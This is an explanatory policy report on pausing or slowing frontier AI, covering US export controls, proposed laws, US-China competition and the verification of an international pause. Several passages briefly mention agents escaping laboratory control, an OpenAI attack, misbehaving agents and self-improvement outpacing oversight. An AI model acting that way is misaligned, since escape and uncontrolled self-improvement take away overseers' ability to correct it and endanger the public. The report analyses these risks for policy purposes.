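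Neither law has led to a well-known fine, which is unsurprising for rules this new. California's maximum fine is also very low for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing power and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A fine of 3% of revenue under the EU law would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion of revenue, which is much more likely to affect its decisions.

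### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets officials impose export controls on a single company without first publishing a rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The US government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way.

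Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the order concerned only foreign nationals. But Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse advanced models. In late June the government let Anthropic release a model to selected partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained what changes or assurances persuaded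 officials to lift the controls.

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 is the closest thing to a trial of a forced halt. It showed that the US government can take a leading model away from its users within a day, without a new law. The order did not go through a review by other agencies, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that it did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The withdrawal did Anthropic no obvious lasting damage, since investors still bought its shares readily about five months later, but customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost it without warning.

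The episode is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from training a model. Export controls apply when a company transfers something to a foreign person or another country, so they do not obviously cover American staff training a model in an American data centre. A similar order could bar foreign researchers from accessing an unfinished model, which would slow a company that employs many of them. But stopping training would probably require a different legal power. The order also depended on Anthropic's control over its weights, because a company can't withdraw an open-weight model.

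Outsiders also can't tell whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. The government published neither the order nor any test results, so they can't compare the models before and after those 19 days.

### Licensing without published rules

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order created no licensing requirement. But the government had just taken two models off the market, and it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as the German broadcaster DW reported. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may not feel free to refuse a government request.

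*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government was close to a final version of the framework by late July, but that it was still unclear which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner wrote. One unanswered question was whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

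Some critics of unwritten licensing want strict regulation. If nobody outside the government can read the rules, a company can't tell how to comply, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. Equal treatment is an especially sensitive issue in Anthropic's case because the company had been in a public dispute with the Defense Department earlier that year over military use of its models. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block models, also wants legal protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

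Officials have some reason for secrecy, because explaining exactly how a model could help a hostile intelligence service might help that service. But a government can publish its procedure and thresholds and grant a right of appeal while keeping test results secret.

The White House has since moved further towards formal supervision. After company leaders signed a voluntary accord in September, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

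### Could the proposed laws slow training?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws that would do much more than require disclosure. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican. Each would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

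Two other bills would allow or require a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous models, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, would halt advanced AI development outright. Amodei's principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) details in *AI*, are not yet a bill.

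| Proposal | Could it slow or stop training? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not directly; the government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | After a new regulator is running |
| MONITOR Act | Not directly; a company would need approval to release an advanced model | After a new regulator is running |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs such as compute | Emergency halts almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
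| AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly, in an emergency | When Homeland Security issues an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, through a pause and a permanent ban | Pause from the start, until a new agency has set its rules |
| Amodei's principles | Yes, by blocking training and delaying the use of new models in AI research | No date; Congress would first have to write a bill |

The MONITOR Act would write the government's current approach into law, which would address much of the criticism of unwritten licensing. But a company waiting for approval could still use its new model internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them. Officials could also set a minimum level of human oversight, which would let them forbid fully automated AI research.

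Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is the 18-month wait for most of these powers. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. The emergency power would cover some of the gap. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, described it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That standard would fit an attack already under way better than a gradual loss of control.

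Amodei's position has become much stricter. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release after testing. The principles he published in November would also let the government block internal training, and would stop companies from training models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. The other principles call for a risk assessment whenever training or internal use begins, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one.

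Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days. If a company finished such a model every three months, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of that research for two thirds to nearly all of the time. Companies could still use older models, so progress would slow but not stop. The rule addresses something that is already happening. Constantin noted that Google DeepMind, a day before Amodei's essay appeared, had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's recent leap.

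Some observers doubt that Anthropic will fight for a law this strong. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than under existing law. Amodei's principles appeared six weeks later. Anthropic's support for actual bill text will be better evidence of its intentions than the leaked draft or the principles.

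No federal proposal is likely to take effect quickly. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

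States may move sooner. On 7 December, California legislators introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research, require a minimum level of spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in that research. A separate bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27 but admits that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been a reason to oppose it. Mowshowitz now thinks AI could begin to improve itself without human help in less than a year, and that this makes waiting for a better bill riskier.

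A California law would cover most of the leading American AI companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But a company might move some of its training or research elsewhere, and the courts would have to decide how far California can regulate work done in another state.

### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from company leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

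A private lawsuit under California's unfair competition law is in principle the quickest way to stop training, because a judge can order a company to stop a practice before the case is decided. But such a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. A non-profit can sometimes meet that test by showing it had to spend money to counter the practice, but it would still have to persuade a judge that training a model is unlawful or unfair. California courts also sometimes decline such cases when deciding them would mean doing a regulator's job. Even an unsuccessful case could be useful if it makes companies hand over internal records about safety.

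### Do officials know enough to regulate?

Many people think it is too early for binding rules because officials do not yet know what the rules should require. The Dispatch, an American magazine, argued in 2025 that waiting to see where problems arise has value, since a government that changes its rules for every innovation can easily get them wrong. Amodei thought much of this was true in 2023 and 2024. He thought the dangers were too vague then and a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws first.

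He now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules, and he compares AI to aviation, where a regulator can ground an aircraft that fails a safety test without having to design one. The comparison is useful but limited, because aviation regulators have decades of crash data and tests that engineers trust, and AI regulators have neither.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed federal rules rely on evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It says the main hazard is that Congress could cancel state laws before building the tests, which could leave the country with neither for years. The three leading bills in December avoid this by keeping stronger state laws in force.

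One response to the lack of tests is to license private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, points out that much of the best independent testing comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that have to negotiate for access to models. A legal requirement for verification would bring in money and talent. It could also create a conflict of interest like the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a common fund.

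Government testers can have the same difficulty. Martino Lena complains that companies still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and when they have tested enough. The EU's AI Office can demand documents but may not see the choices behind them. More access would help, and embedded evaluators would have the most. Governments' lack of knowledge is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, but a poor reason to avoid rules that make companies share what they know.

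### What Europe's privacy law cost

Opponents also expect regulation to delay useful products and protect large companies from smaller competitors. The best measurements of such harms come from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how organisations use personal data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps available, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR,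 the European firms stored 26% less data, consistent with a 20% rise in the cost of data.

Some evidence suggests that large companies gained from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

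These studies measure the harm the GDPR caused but not the value of the extra privacy, so they cannot show that the law was a mistake. They show that a law can remove many small products from a market within months, and that the loss may be hard to notice because people don't know about the apps that were never made.

The GDPR is only partly comparable to frontier AI laws. It applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including small app developers with no lawyers. SB 53 applies its main duties to a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, each of them would spend less than 1% of its revenue on it. The GDPR is a better guide to what could happen if lawmakers extended AI rules to everyone who builds products on the models, as the EU AI Act does for some high-risk uses.

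The cost still falls more heavily on a company just above the threshold than on its largest rivals, since the same $5 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company ten times the size. A revenue threshold can also miss a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to address both problems by increasing the duties in steps. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents, but only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit.

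None of this measures the cost of slowing development itself, which could be far larger than anything in the GDPR studies.

### Rules on models or on uses

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to controlling AI mainly through the models, because they argue that the danger usually depends on how people use them. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud. They would also rather strengthen defences outside the models against biological weapons.

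They call this resilience, and contrast it with policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies would be hard to enforce as models became cheaper, and would concentrate power in a few companies that could all fail in the same way. They support better incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their argument counts against licensing and pauses much more than against laws like SB 53. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

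The attack on Hugging Face supports part of their case, since the company's security staff helped to end it. So does the falling price of AI, because attackers will eventually have cheap models that no American law can withdraw. But the attack began inside a developer's test, before there was any product or customer. A rule on uses would have applied only if it also covered what companies do internally, which would make it hard to distinguish from a rule on developers.

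Resilience also takes time to build. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws, the software's maintainers had to fix them. If a similar model had been generally available from the first day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them.

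## Whether a pause in only some countries would work

A law in California or the EU cannot stop a company in China from training a model. If the United States paused and China carried on, American companies would lose their lead and perhaps some of their researchers and investors. Others would build the systems that American companies had not, possibly with less care. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months might also keep growing, so a country that had paused could not count on catching up later. Its people would have given up some of AI's benefits and would still face the danger.

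This objection is much stronger against a long halt to training than against required tests and incident reports, which would reduce a country's lead only slightly.

### How Trump and the Chinese government answered

President Trump made a version of this argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also thought winning would help address the risks. He accepted that AI might need some guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

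Winning the AI race protects Americans if the main danger is what a rival government would do with powerful AI. It helps much less if developers cannot control their own systems, because agents that escape from an American laboratory are dangerous no matter which country is ahead. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people who think loss of control is unlikely.

The Chinese government also criticized Amodei's essay. He had written that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry saw the essay as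 more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to The Next Web's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

In the remarks reporters quoted, neither ministry said whether China would slow down if American companies did. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. This is a difficulty for Amodei's plan, because the restrictions that would preserve the American lead during a slowdown also give China a reason to distrust the people proposing it.

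### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023 every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch's figures run to about the end of 2025.

Other accounts describe a much smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

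A small gap in scores can mean a lag of several months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored about 152 on Epoch's index. That was only 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159 and came out the same week. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. The percentage means little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Kimi's score is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 148 to 159, so an average over many models is a better guide than any single comparison.

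The gap may have changed during 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, so China was probably only about four months behind at that point. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on copying. These comparisons mostly cover released models, and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

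The open-weight gap matters for a pause even if China never takes the lead. If foreign developers kept up their pace, then about four months into an American pause, anyone in the United States could download a model as capable as the best one on sale when the pause began. As the pause went on, American criminals could download foreign models more capable than any that American companies had built before they stopped.

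### Who has the chips

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the advantage in computing power at about nine to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the large AI computing clusters in the study's dataset and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese clusters are harder to find. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

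RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) argued that America's advantage in chips mattered more than any lead in models. It also predicted that China would probably match American models before the end of 2025, which did not happen by Epoch's measure.

The United States depends on other countries for its chips. Nvidia designs many of them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Most of the high-speed memory comes from South Korea, and Japan supplies many of the materials and tools. China can make AI chips without the Dutch machines, and Huawei sells some, but in smaller numbers and with lower performance. Together, the countries in this chain could therefore limit China's computing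 power. This would take time, because chips already in China will keep working for years, and Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad.

Chips also limit how quickly development could move out of a country that paused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest planned construction time for a data centre using a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, is 12 months. The quickest build of any frontier data centre so far took about four months. An American company could move sooner by renting existing data centres abroad, but a US law could still apply to it there, since the government can regulate American companies overseas and control exports of American chips.

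### What a 12-month pause would do to the lead

Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and pauses for *T* months. Let *s* be the rival's speed during the pause, as a fraction of its speed before. The US lead after the pause is *L* − *s* × *T*. With a seven-month lead and a 12-month pause, a rival that continues at full speed is five months ahead when the pause ends. A rival that slows to half speed makes six months of progress, so it is still one month behind. The table repeats the calculation for the smallest, average and largest gaps that Epoch AI has measured.

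| American lead before a 12-month pause | After it, with the rival at full speed | After it, with the rival at half speed | Rival speed that would just use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months behind | 2 months behind | 33% |
| 7 months | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead | 58% |
| 14 months | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 117% |

Pacing would use up a lead more slowly than a pause would. If American companies moved at half speed and the rival at full speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a seven-month lead would last 14 months. A six-week delay by every American company, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would shorten the lead by a month and a half.

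The table is based on steady progress, an assumption that fails if the rival reaches recursive self-improvement during the pause. Being five months behind could then be much worse than it sounds.

### Do Chinese developers depend on American AI?

The half-speed figure is only an assumption. How much Chinese developers would slow down depends on how much they get from the United States. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, ABC News reported. According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agencies named six companies, and analysts told Fortune that copying was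 not the only explanation for China's progress. Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less computing power.

The commentary *America First* expresses confidence that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, borrowed something from American models. It also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies now use. It concludes that slowing American AI would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too.

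In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models to help with research as other routes besides distillation. They argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, which we can't infer from today's gap.

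The steady gap is also weak evidence of reliance. Developers with a fraction of the computing power would normally fall further behind, but Chinese developers have not. Copying could explain how they make up the difference, but greater efficiency and published research could explain it equally well.

Even if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a pause would not preserve the whole American lead. A developer that is seven months behind can keep copying stronger American models until it catches up. If it moved at full speed for those seven months and at half speed for the other five, it would finish the pause 2.5 months ahead, rather than one month behind, as it would at half speed throughout. American companies could prevent some of this copying by detecting and blocking the accounts that Chinese developers use. A chip shortage, by contrast, would slow a rival from the first day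 of the pause.

### Pauses in the EU, the United States and the chipmaking countries

The effect of a pause therefore depends greatly on which countries take part.

| Who pauses | Does it slow the world's frontier? | Does it protect residents? | What happens to access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU alone | Hardly at all | From unsafe products on sale there, but not from attacks that begin elsewhere | Europeans wait longer if the pause covers releases |
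| The United States alone | Yes, until a rival catches up | From accidents in American laboratories, but not from foreign models | Everyone waits longer for new American models |
| The United States and the countries that control chip supply | Yes, probably for longer | More fully, as long as the chip controls hold | Everyone waits longer, and China also gets fewer chips |

Halting training at European developers such as Mistral would not affect the frontier, because they are too far behind. The EU's best means of slowing AI worldwide would be to stop ASML from selling chipmaking machines, but that is a very different policy from pausing AI at home. It would also work slowly, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have.

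A pause by the United States alone would stop the leading AI companies, and it would directly address incidents like the July attack, which began inside OpenAI. Americans would be safer as long as their own developers were the most likely source of a catastrophe. That could change once a foreign developer caught up, especially if it took fewer precautions.

Amodei prefers something closer to the arrangement with chipmaking allies, because tighter chip controls would make it easier for democracies to slow down. Even so, he called China's progress "the toughest dilemma", Geo News reported. The allies would have to give up sales to China. China could also retaliate, such as by restricting exports of rare earth metals, whose supply it dominates, as it did in 2025. And the longer the controls last, the more China gains by building its own chip industry, so the controls are better at protecting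 a pause of one or two years than a permanent ban.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

No country has yet tried a pause in training, but Italy cut off access to a leading AI product in 2023. On 31 March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

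*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. The two groups' output was very similar on working days before Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

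Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a significant increase at the same time in Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They concluded that people got round the ban quickly but lost some working time doing so. The fall of a half in software releases is not a good measure of ChatGPT's value to programmers, because it lasted two days and releases are only part of a programmer's work.

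Later estimates are less dramatic. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports, in an appendix on circumvention, an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity in one of its samples. This average includes people who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, so it understates the effect on those who lost access. If a quarter of users had evaded the ban, the drop among the rest would have been about 12%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. GitHub Copilot stayed available throughout, so none of these studies measures the loss of all AI.

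OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after it had explained its use of data more clearly and given Europeans a way to object to that use. So a single country got a leading company to change its conduct. But the ban did not slow the development of AI, and many Italians used VPNs to get around it. A pause in training would be harder to evade, since a company cannot hide a data centre with a VPN.

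### Reasons to go first

A country with a lead can use some of it for safety. Parrack thinks the United States could do this by capping the compute that companies use for research while they continue to sell AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, but this might make its research only 1.9 times as fast because each additional experiment adds less. An American company could therefore match a Chinese one's research speed with about 29% of its own compute, keep its lead, and use much of the rest for safety and security.

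The United States could also run far more AI than China. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. That would be a large economic and military advantage even if their models were about equally good.

Parrack adds that racing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise eliminate the lead overnight.

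This evidence supports pacing more than it supports a complete halt, during which American research speed would be zero no matter how many chips the country had. The numbers also depend on China's compute staying divided among its companies. If the Chinese government pooled it while antitrust law kept American companies from pooling theirs, a single American company might not have much of an advantage. Still, the numbers suggest that an American company that fell behind could catch up. If it was five months behind and worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would catch up in less than six months, unless the rival's AI had begun to speed up its own development.

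Rules in a large market can also spread abroad without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It happens because companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. In 2018, for example, Microsoft offered the main rights in the EU's privacy law to its customers worldwide. The effect could work well for safety tests, since the results of testing a model for Europe apply to the same model elsewhere, but it would work badly for a pause, because a company can leave the market that pauses and sell in others. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

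A slowdown by the leading country might also make it easier to begin negotiations. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called in September for a compact between the United States and China. The two governments have since begun to talk about AI. An American slowdown would help answer the Chinese accusation that talk of safety is a cover for containment, particularly if it came before any new chip controls. But the United States should probably keep some of its lead. Finke notes that countries' incentives to sign an agreement may depend heavily on the gap between them, and a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return.

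Biological weapons are a partly encouraging precedent. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and less than three years later both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspection system that might have caught it.

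## Whether an international pause could be checked and enforced

Two countries that paused AI together would have at least as much reason to suspect each other as the members of the biological weapons treaty did. Each would therefore want to check something the other could not easily hide, which in most proposals is chips.

### Why chips

Anyone can copy the data and methods for training a frontier model onto a drive, but a country has to buy or make the chips, house them and supply them with electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the TSMC process behind most AI chips runs in only two or three factories. These researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns superintelligence could kill everyone. Much of the detailed research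 on checking a pause comes from MIRI, whose researchers want a pause but are open about what does not work yet.

Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images show the substations and waste heat of a site that large. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

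### Four kinds of check

Proposals rely mainly on four kinds of check, which differ in how soon they could start and how much they would reveal.

| Check | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it costs in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Chips that go missing from a declared site or on the way from the factory | Registers and sales records could start at once; chips that report their own location need better security | The number and location of a country's chips |
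| Data centre inspections | Undeclared chips at a known or suspected site | Could start as soon as governments admit inspectors | Foreign officials may see commercial or military facilities |
| Reports on large training runs | Training above a limit on declared chips | Reports could start soon; most ways of confirming them need years of research | Training code and data, in the strictest designs |
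| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false reports and secret research | Ready, with many precedents | Little by design, but governments cannot control what people disclose |

Counting chips is fairly easy if a government cooperates. Inspectors would compare its chip register with chipmakers' sales records, visit the sites and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. Undeclared chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model.

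A chip could instead report its location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. That would spare countries many of the visits. But someone who broke the chip's security could make it report a false location. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought chips secure enough to resist a government were still two to five years away.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and most proposals would allow the second use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that operators could record all the work done on their chips, and that inspectors could repeat a sample of it to check the record. It would be hard to arrange a data centre for this that both governments trusted not to leak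 the code. A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that they can still run models for users but cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. The checks that could start soonest are therefore the most intrusive. Governments might accept them if they feared a catastrophe enough, but would be reluctant to let a rival's officials into data centres that also served their armed forces.

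Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras would miss, such as an order to falsify a register. The US securities regulator offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. But an engineer in an authoritarian country would still risk far more by speaking up, so whistleblowing would probably expose American cheating better than Chinese cheating.

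Chips could also enforce a limit themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware with a built-in ceiling on operations, or hardware that works only under licence. That would prevent banned training instead of detecting it afterwards, but the hardware is not ready.

### A draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the full text of a possible agreement. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think a halt by those two countries alone would last only until the next most advanced developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

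| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only at a declared and monitored site |
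| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training that starts at a hundredth of the computing threshold in California's law and a tenth of the one in the EU's. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

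They set the limit at 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore carry on much as before, while secretly training a banned model on so few chips would take a long time. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and move them to monitored sites, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

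A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of approval. However, the agreement's governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious weakness. The treaty banning chemical weapons does not let countries refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one under it.

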